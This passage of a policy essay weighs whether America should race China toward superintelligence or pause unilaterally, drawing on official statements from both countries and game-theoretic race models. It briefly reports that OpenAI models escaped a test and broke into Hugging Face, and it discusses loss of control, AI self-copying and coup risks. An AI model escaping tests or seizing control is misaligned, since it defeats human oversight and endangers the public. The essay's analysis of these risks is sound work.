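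Even a project that stayed under control could defeat its own purpose. People usually want America to win in order to protect liberal democracy, but whoever ran the system would find it much easier to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman think the system would need to refuse some orders from its own operators, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Designing such a system is partly a political problem, and a project built quickly and in secret gives the public no chance to help solve it. To illustrate the combined risk with invented odds, a state with an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers would have only a 51% chance of getting past them all, and it might still lose the race.

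The case for holding back is strongest against people who expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage. Someone who agrees with Fearon that AI won't overturn nuclear deterrence has less reason to fear a Chinese attack on American data centres, but also less reason to race.

It also doesn't show that a country should hold back alone. In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, a country does better to build if its rival builds. Losing the race may be dangerous even if winning it would be terrible. To justify holding back while a rival continues, one has to show that joining the race is worse than leaving the rival to build alone.

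Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is certain to build superintelligence and has a 20% chance of losing control of it if it builds alone. If America builds it too, the hurry raises the chance that somebody loses control to 50%. If neither loses control, each country is equally likely to win.

| America's choice | Loss of control | Chinese dominance | American victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 20% | 80% | 0% |
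| Races | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If an American victory counts as no loss, holding back is better as long as Chinese dominance is less than about 55% as bad as losing control. But if racing raises the chance of losing control only from 20% to 25%, holding back is better only if dominance is less than about 12% as bad. So the case for holding back alone depends heavily on how much danger a second country adds by racing, and much less on how dangerous the technology is in itself. If the technology were nearly certain to kill everyone no matter who built it, one country would gain little except time by holding back.

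The case for holding back is easier to make when there is little to gain from building, which is one reason biologists could appeal in 2024 for nobody to create mirror life. In each case, people who argue from self-interest deny the fourth premise of the argument for building, that the home country's programme reduces the danger by more than it adds. Katzke and Futerman also question the third premise, that building reduces the danger from the rival at all, because the programme gives the rival something to steal or a reason to attack.

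### Stopping first in order to bargain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before China has agreed to anything. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out the group's plan in reply to Amodei's November essay. The pause is meant to buy time and "signal seriousness to China" while America tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race no matter what. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

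The project considers two possible deals. Under Plan A, companies in several countries would keep improving AI, but slowly, over "maybe a decade or so" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Plan S is a full pause, which *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes as permanent. But for Plan S, Lifland links to a draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would halt dangerous advances only until developers could proceed without risking catastrophe. People could keep using the AI they already had.

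Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown alone would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. If the work took five years and America's lead were six months, using the entire lead would provide only a tenth of the time needed.

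Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule would cover every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he has less need for a treaty.

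Pausing first should do more to persuade China than a speech would, because the country that pauses gives up a great deal. Beijing's angry response to Amodei's September essay is weak evidence either way, because, as Stan notes, the essay also asked Washington to deny China chips and chip-making equipment. Nobody has tried pausing first with AI, but President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union is a loose precedent.

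Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so America must be ready to back its offer of a mutual deal with a threat. An American pause would partly meet China's objection, since China could use the time to catch up. But it would also weaken China's reason to sign, because a government six months behind could catch up by negotiating for six months while America paused. The AI Futures Project's plan would therefore work only if American officials could tell slow bargaining from stalling.

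The plan can make sense even if an agreement is unlikely. Suppose that racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, that a deal would cut the risk to 2%, and that failed talks would raise it to 21% by using up some of the lead. Pausing to negotiate is then worthwhile if the chance of a deal is above about 5%. If failed talks would raise the risk to 25%, the chance of a deal has to be above about 22%. Someone who agrees with Amodei that China is very unlikely to join a pause could still favour trying one first, provided that a failed attempt would add little risk.

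In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes how one company could pause alone. It would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause if others do would be easier to obtain, because keeping it requires acting on ambiguous evidence about competitors, which companies tend not to do. Governments are more used to acting on such evidence, but they may find it harder to restart a programme they have stopped by law.

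Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the calls to stop first could backfire. He coined SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and criticises its supporters for having no plan if the race goes on. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that much of the remaining hope lies in careful companies being ahead when AI becomes dangerous. Those companies would give up that chance by stopping. Mowshowitz agrees that extreme forms of SURA could do this damage, but expects reasonable forms to help even if no global pause follows. Alexander's complaint about having no plan does not apply to the AI Futures Project, which says what America should do if talks fail.

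People who favor stopping unilaterally reject the first premise of the argument for building, that the rival will build regardless of what the home country does. They only need to think there is a fair chance that the premise is false.

### Wrongs that someone else would commit

The moral argument is that a wrong is still a wrong even if someone else would otherwise commit it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job working on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the work more eagerly. Williams thought that simply telling George to take the job overlooks his integrity, meaning his loyalty to the commitments that make him who he is.

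Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, disagreed. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of a paper by Glover, he held that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people often believe this of actions that do make a difference. In one example, 100 bandits each take a single bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. Nobody would notice one missing bean, yet each bandit has taken a whole lunch's worth. One person's action can also lead others to do the same, as when people stop voting for a losing party because others have stopped. A government that joins a race because it would happen anyway can similarly speed it up a little and give the next government a reason to join.

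"Someone else will do it" works best as an excuse when doing the thing keeps someone else from doing it. If George takes the job, the enthusiast doesn't get it. Politicians defend arms sales in a similar way, saying that an oppressive regime would only buy its weapons elsewhere. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* discusses this defence and argues that the sales can still make the regime's victims worse off, because some of the harm adds to what they suffer instead of replacing harm that another seller would have done.

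A national weapons programme usually runs alongside a rival's programme rather than replacing it. If America builds a weapon that China is also building, two countries have it instead of one. America may still have a good reason to build it, such as deterrence, but it can't argue that the weapon would have existed anyway, because America's own weapon would not have. The same applies to superintelligence, unless the first country to build it could stop others from building it too.

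Holding back is easier to defend for heritable genome editing than for AI, even for people who judge actions only by their results. Suppose a country's clinics would alter 100 embryos a year, and a ban would send 30 of the couples abroad. There would be 70 fewer altered children a year, even if no foreign clinic stopped. The ban would increase the total harm only if the foreign clinics were more than about three times as dangerous for each child. A mistake abroad would also mainly affect the altered child and its descendants, whereas an escaped AI could reach the country that held back.

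Few people think results don't matter at all. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. George's refusal would look self-indulgent if his replacement would develop a weapon that killed millions, but taking the job would look like making excuses if the replacement would only work a little faster. On an intermediate view, George may take the job in some cases, but he should then work as harmlessly as he can, admit that the work is bad and press for a law banning it. An AI company that says it builds AI only because worse companies otherwise would could be held to the same standard.

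Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, applies the moral argument to Alexander's fallback plan, in which careful companies race ahead and pause together just before AI becomes dangerous. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he sums up the plan's reasoning as "Powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys", so we should build it first. He thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and that this one fails because almost everyone thinks they are the good guys. If Washington and Beijing each build powerful AI because they expect the other to, each makes the other's prediction come true. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he favours bargaining too, and that a mutual pause is his first choice. Alexander and Buterin therefore disagree mainly about what to do if bargaining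 fails, and Buterin's rule gives limited help with a rival who won't follow it.

A person could accept all four premises and still make the moral argument. Its supporters deny that the conclusion follows, because they think some acts are wrong even when they lower the total danger. This makes the argument hard to refute with evidence about China, but also unlikely to persuade anyone who sees building AI as a risk to manage rather than a moral wrong.

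### The "gift to China"

The most common objection to a pause is that it would hand the lead to China. Leavy thinks even Amodei's slowdown would do so. He sees two ways to win in AI, reaching superintelligence first or owning the free models everyone else builds on, and he thinks the slowdown threatens both. China already leads in free models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months, and Leavy believes developing countries' reliance on such models gives China great leverage.

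In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) replies that America's real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers.

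Parrack adds that racing is slower than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give laboratories time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could take much of the lead overnight by stealing the models.

This is a good answer to Leavy on slowing down, but not on stopping. A laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power still falls behind if it does no research, and Parrack's figures are little help in predicting who would supply the developing world with free models. The AI Futures Project would limit the loss by restarting research if talks fail. Some of the lead would be gone by then, and whether that loss is justified depends on the chance of a deal.

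### Fear of coming second

Another objection is that governments will race even if they accept that the technology may destroy them. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this the "suicide region". Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Each therefore has a reason to launch a system before it is ready, which would endanger everyone for a benefit that only the winner would receive.

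The objection has some force. In the table above, a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction sees a 100% chance of ruin if it holds back and a 75% chance if it races, so it races. Telling such a government that racing is dangerous won't change its mind, because it already knows. But if both governments held back, neither would face defeat or extinction. Katzke and Futerman would reply that this fear gives each side a reason to reassure the other, and that the worse the race looks to both, the less certain each needs to be that the other has stopped. The Lowy Institute article argues that trust won't be enough and that the two countries would have to change the incentives.

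### Restarting after a pause

Some people worry that a pause would last too long. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress in AI depends on a rush of investment. If a pause scared investors off, they might not come back, and progress would slow to the pace at which chips improve. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that the powers needed to enforce a worldwide pause could lead to permanent global tyranny.

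Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it strange to fear that AI development, once paused, would never restart, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

Neither worry applies very well to a country that pauses alone. It wouldn't need to police the world, and its rivals would go on building, so superintelligence would probably still arrive. The more realistic danger is that its investors and researchers would have gone elsewhere by the time it decided to restart. Irving's proposal to move researchers to other work would help keep them, but investors might be harder to keep.

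## Whether there is one race, and what China and the United States say they want

People who debate whether to build or hold back often assume that America and China are racing toward the same goal. Some people dispute this. If they are right, a country that slows down has less to lose, and China may be less committed to building superintelligence than supporters of building assume.

### Reasons to doubt that there is a race

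Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line. The space race ended when someone stood on the Moon, but they describe military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no end point. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They think officials who want this should say so, because it is far from what people normally mean by winning a race.

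They also think coming first is worth little. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. AI products also have few network effects, meaning that a chatbot doesn't become much more useful as more people use it, so customers can easily leave for a cheaper one.

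Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They say these leads last because the technologies require factories, capital and unwritten know-how, whereas AI ideas spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. But AI also runs on those chips. A country that can't make or buy enough of them may be unable to train a model as good as a rival's, even if it understands that model perfectly. So a country may lose its lead in ideas quickly but keep its lead in computing power for years.

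Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having. They object that officials who call the competition a race stop weighing the costs and benefits of regulation the way they would for medicines or cars. They also worry that the label helps to create a race, through the security dilemma.

Scott Alexander made a similar argument when GPT-4 was new. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he asks who won the electricity race. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers spread in much the same way. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, and there was no slightly worse atomic bomb that could destroy only half a city. But when America built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly less stealthy planes. Alexander thought AI was more like the bomber,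 so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI instead of none.

These examples show that the inventor's country rarely keeps its advantage, but not that falling behind is harmless. British steamships helped defeat China, which had none, in the First Opium War. Every developed country eventually got steam engines, but too late to help China in that war, which ended in 1842.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), the Chinese scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai object to comparing AI with nuclear technology at all. They describe two mistakes. One is to treat AI like nuclear technology because both are disruptive, ignoring how differently they work. The other is to treat the rivalry as a second Cold War, which leaves out every country except America and China.

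### AI that improves itself

The usual reply is that a car can't design a better car, but an AI that does AI research may be able to build a better AI. A short lead could then grow very large. Alexander agrees that there would really be a race, but only in this case. China might be six months ahead one night and have nuclear fusion and starships the next morning. Like Katzke and Futerman, however, he thinks such a fast jump would leave too little time to keep the AI under control. He accuses many advocates of racing of calling AI an ordinary technology when someone asks for safety work and a decisive one when someone asks for a delay.

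Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI self-improvement would create a lasting lead even if it happened. They expect diminishing returns and limits from hardware, factories and electricity. They think a follower whose AI began to improve itself a little later would soon catch up.

Whether a country that starts later would catch up depends on how capability grows. Suppose one country starts six months before the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the leader's advantage keeps growing. If capability rises by one unit every six months, the leader is twice as capable when it has two units and the follower has one, but only 10% more capable when it has 11 and the follower has 10.

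Alexander was sceptical of AI self-improvement partly because computing power often limited progress. The case against his view is now stronger, because AI does much more of the work of building its successors. His argument also leaves out the possibility that AI improves over a year or two, faster than an ordinary technology but not overnight. That would be fast enough to open a large gap between competitors but slow enough for people to fix some of AI's faults. Competitors would then have good reasons both to want a lead and to fear losing control, and Amodei's plan to use a lead to work on safety makes most sense in that case.

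### What Washington says it wants

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson quote its opening, which says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan describes a prize broader than superintelligence, saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain wide economic and military benefits. It therefore covers data centres, electricity and exports of American AI, though it also recommends research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

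Other officials have been less measured. Vice President Vance worried that if America paused for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI be added to a range of military systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, shares the worry and has warned that a country behind China in AI would fall behind in everything.

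Hegseth's remark is the most telling of these because he directly compared the two risks and had the authority to act on it. The others show that American leaders want to be ahead, but not what they want to be ahead in. Official use of the word "superintelligence" is no longer a reliable sign of their aims either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general.

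### What Beijing says it wants

China's main domestic policy, "AI Plus", is mostly about using AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet those targets with models well behind the best. But the government also wants to lead. In 2017 it set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese writers use the language of racing too. Zhou Li's essay on AI and world order, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), describes an escalating contest between models and says that every major country sees AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development.

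Abroad, China presents itself as the champion of countries that have little AI of their own. In its global governance action plan of July 2025, it called for open-source sharing, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. A year later, the World AI Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai.

Chinese regulators raised the risk of losing control of AI well before the American warnings of 2026. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a September 2024 safety framework in which they did not rule out future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and competing with people for control. In a revised version a year later, they added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

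In these statements, control of AI by humans is hard to separate from control by the Party. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). An AI that nobody controlled would threaten everyone, including the Party. An AI that helped citizens organise against the Party would also threaten it, but many people elsewhere would not consider that a safety problem.

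#### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an unusually stark warning in an essay signed Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), on how to meet the challenges of governing AI worldwide, states that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can handle such risks alone because they cross borders.

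The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to share tools for finding software flaws and fake videos, set safety red lines, keep AI under human control, and build trust by cooperating first on subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan also wants room for industry to experiment, and complains about countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the UN. The essay contains no proposal to pause or slow the development of more capable AI, and at the end Qing Yuan urges readers to ride the "fine horse" of AI and be at the forefront.

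Zhong Yan was more explicit in an earlier commentary on Qiushi's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Writing in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Zhong called loss of control a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. Zhong said the answer was to speed up governance while developing AI, and "by no means" to refuse to develop it.

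Qiushi exists partly to explain the leadership's thinking to Party members. Its editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival that the leaders thought foolish, so the essay is good evidence that Chinese officials are now allowed to discuss the danger openly. It is weak evidence of what the government would give up to avoid that danger, because it doesn't reveal budgets or secret projects, or whether anyone would stop a Chinese company from training a model that might match the best American one. The warning also serves a diplomatic purpose, because a danger that no country can handle alone strengthens China's case against export controls. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version on the journal's website, kept the warning and dropped the complaint about export controls. That counts slightly against the warning being only a pretext, though the shorter version reprints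 only the part of the essay about challenges.

### How Beijing reads calls for a slowdown

China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei's September essay two days after it appeared. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry accused America of pursuing technological hegemony three days before the essay appeared, though some news reports presented the charge as another reply to Amodei. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was answering three American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In the ministry's full statement, *美指控我AI企业蒸馏其模型 于事无凭于法无据* (2026), the spokesperson said that Washington wanted America alone to win instead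 of humanity winning together. The spokesperson also offered talks on AI, so the statement is not evidence that Beijing had rejected a slowdown.

The harshest replies to Amodei came from Global Times. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China, even if it might look like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed for the newspaper, predicted that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

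Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) is right that Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead. It quotes his hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". This doesn't show that his fear of losing control is insincere, since someone can sincerely want both safety and a lead. The article also includes a more careful view from Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei. Liu said that AI companies raise their own value by presenting AI as decisive for national security, but that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

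Global Times is a poor guide to what Chinese officials would accept in private. Its reporters choose which experts to quote, and its nationalist tone suits its readers. But Chinese negotiators would probably raise the same objection. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put it as a question to Castillo and Chan: if America wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to advanced computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" An American offer that limited both countries would test Beijing's attitude better than Amodei's essay did.

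Some people outside both governments take the warning seriously but do not accept the rivalry. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the warning should not be used as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the conflict with Beijing.

### Biotechnology

The two countries' stated goals are closer in biotechnology. Both governments want new medicines, better crops, a large domestic industry and less dependence on the other. Neither presents creating more dangerous pathogens or genetically edited children as a national goal, and China forbids implanting edited embryos.

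China and the United States both restrict foreign access to their citizens' genetic data. Chinese regulations from 2019 forbid foreign organisations from collecting or storing Chinese genetic material in China or sending it abroad, although they can do approved research with Chinese partners. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred deals that would give China or any of five other countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. These rules could slow research on diseases that affect both populations, and they would not prevent a laboratory accident.

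The two states differ most sharply in how they use genetics on their own people. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents between 12 and 65. The United States also has a very large DNA database, and since 2020 it has taken samples from most people in immigration detention. But American police generally need a legal ground connected to the individual, such as an arrest, and people can challenge the police in court. In Xinjiang the authorities sampled nearly a whole population, much of which belonged to an ethnic minority already under heavy surveillance.

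Suspicion is greatest about military work. Both countries have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. American officials have repeatedly said that research at Chinese military medical institutes raises concerns about compliance, and Chinese officials have made accusations about American laboratories. Neither government has published proof that the other has a biological weapons programme. Research on vaccines and detection can look like preparation for an attack, so each country has grounds for suspicion even if both are complying with the treaty.

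### Where the aims conflict

Both governments want economic growth, better health care and AI that stays under human control. They also compete for things such as foreign customers and talented researchers. This is ordinary competition, and either country could come second without disaster.

The conflict over political control is deeper. Qing Yuan writes that America and Europe start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries balance individual and public interests and care more about a fair chance to develop. That description flatters the Chinese government, which does not let citizens vote on where the balance lies. It also covers many developing countries that are democracies. But it identifies a real disagreement over what people should be allowed to do with AI and how far a state should be able to use it on them.

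The argument over standards follows from this. The American plan treats setting the world's standards as a reward for having the largest AI ecosystem. China wants rules made through the UN and says that every country has the right to choose its own way of governing AI. That principle protects small countries from having American rules forced on them, and it also protects the Chinese government from foreign criticism of its censorship and surveillance. On those terms, Beijing would reject an international ban on using AI to track a religious minority, but it might accept one on letting an AI copy itself onto outside computers.

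The two countries differ less on openness than either claims. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret, but the American Action Plan also encourages open models. Openness helps a country that is behind because it attracts users and undercuts the leader's prices. Chinese companies might publish less if they took the lead.

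### How much it matters who leads

People who fear a Chinese lead point out that the Communist Party already censors the press, jails critics and has put large numbers of Uyghurs in camps. Every government depends on police, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI could make their refusal matter much less. Unlike American leaders, a Chinese leader doesn't face elections, courts or a free press. If AI let whoever held it stay in power for good, the difference between a government that voters can remove and one they can't would be enormous.

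Alexander thinks the difference matters less than it seems if AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. He argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a superintelligence. He also expects there would be so much wealth that even a selfish ruler could let everyone live well. He therefore thinks any ruler who isn't a sadist would be acceptable, and that Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all qualify. He would not give up much of humanity's chance of survival to choose which of them ruled.

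Alexander's argument seems too optimistic about absolute power. Rulers also persecute people because they dislike a religion, want to reshape a culture or think they know how others should live, and those motives would remain after any threat was gone. A ruler who could not lose power would also never have to correct a mistake. The argument works better against people who would accept a high risk of extinction to stop China than against people who simply prefer an American lead.

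The danger of a coup that Katzke and Futerman describe also reduces the advantage of an American lead compared with a Chinese one. That advantage would depend on whether courts, Congress and the people running the system could prevent a coup. They start out better placed to do so than their Chinese counterparts.

The Party's love of power may even make its handling of AI safer, because a government that tolerates no rivals has a strong reason to stop an AI that could become one. Chinese officials can also intervene in a company faster than American officials usually can. But people in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors. A Chinese engineer who saw a model misbehaving could warn officials, but might go to prison for warning the public. An American engineer has a better chance of being heard outside the company, though people may not act on the warning.

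A Chinese lead should be compared with an American one, not with a world where nobody dominates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction counts as a loss of 100, Chinese dominance as 20 and American dominance as 10, and that a Chinese project has a 10% chance of causing extinction. The expected loss from the Chinese project is then 28 (10% of 100 plus 90% of 20). An American project would be preferable as long as its own chance of causing extinction was below 20%. A Brazilian might rate American dominance at 18 and would then accept an American risk of only about 12%, so a Brazilian and an American could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the United States should hurry.

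If AI stays closer to an ordinary technology, extinction is less of a worry, and the question of which country leads resembles older questions about trade and military power. A Chinese lead could still hurt Taiwan, dissidents abroad and countries that depend on Chinese systems. Americans would have reason to resist that lead, but little reason to accept a serious risk of losing control of AI to do so.

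### How to tell whether China is racing for superintelligence

The public evidence is mixed. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. Even with another $56 billion, a high estimate of Chinese government funding, China's total is less than a quarter of the American private total. Beijing has also turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, apparently to protect Chinese chip makers. That decision is easier to explain if Beijing is preparing for a contest of ten years or more, since a government desperate to reach superintelligence within two years would probably have taken the chips.

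Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than the government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal. The state might allow companies to race for superintelligence even if it is not racing itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of American policy, claims that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That would be evidence against a secret weapons project, but the state could still take over a company's best model later, and the companies could lose control of their systems without any military involvement.

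How China uses scarce resources would be better evidence. Signs of a race would include officials pooling the country's best chips for one giant training project, merging rival laboratories, restricting researchers' travel or telling companies to stop publishing their strongest models. Prioritizing AI that automates AI research over AI for factories and hospitals would be even stronger evidence. No single sign would be conclusive, since a government might restrict travel only to prevent spying, but several together would be hard to explain if Beijing mainly wanted to spread existing AI through the economy.

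Restraint that required China to sacrifice something would be evidence against a race. For example, regulators might delay a leading model because of a safety problem, or limit self-improving AI by law and enforce the limit against a favoured company. China gives up much less by making speeches about human control. Real restraint is hard to observe while China is behind, because a Chinese laboratory that has not built a more capable model may be holding back or may lack the chips.

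## What models and experiments show about racing and safety

Much of the argument over racing depends on whether competition makes developers careless. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models, in which imaginary players do whatever serves them best, and more recently with experiments on people and AI systems. A model can show when a player would gain from cutting corners, but its designer has to assume how dangerous the technology is rather than learn it from the model.

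### A race to build first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, and several later researchers have built on this model. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

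Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who succeeds when enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, the gap between the most and least able teams can be twice as large as the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

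Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that slightly lowers its safety level, s, raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and it gains s × e by winning instead of a rival. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(n × e). If that value is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

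With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If µ is 2 instead, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams and µ still at 2, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to what the teams know, with µ at 2 throughout.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
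|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners will work. If a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks when it is weak and smaller ones when it is strong. The strongest team wins, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on the gap between the top two. The leader has to cut its precautions until the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting further, which happens when the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity. Two very able teams that are 0.1 apart, with an enmity of 1, therefore produce a 90% chance of disaster. But when both enmity and µ are low, the race can be safer if teams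 know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

No team in the model can drop out, so it covers how carefully teams build but not whether they should build at all. It also assumes that any team can make its technology completely safe by falling back one point. If nobody knows how to make the technology safe at any speed, the danger is greater than in the model.

### What rivals know about each other

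In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a similar race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes winning much more likely. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

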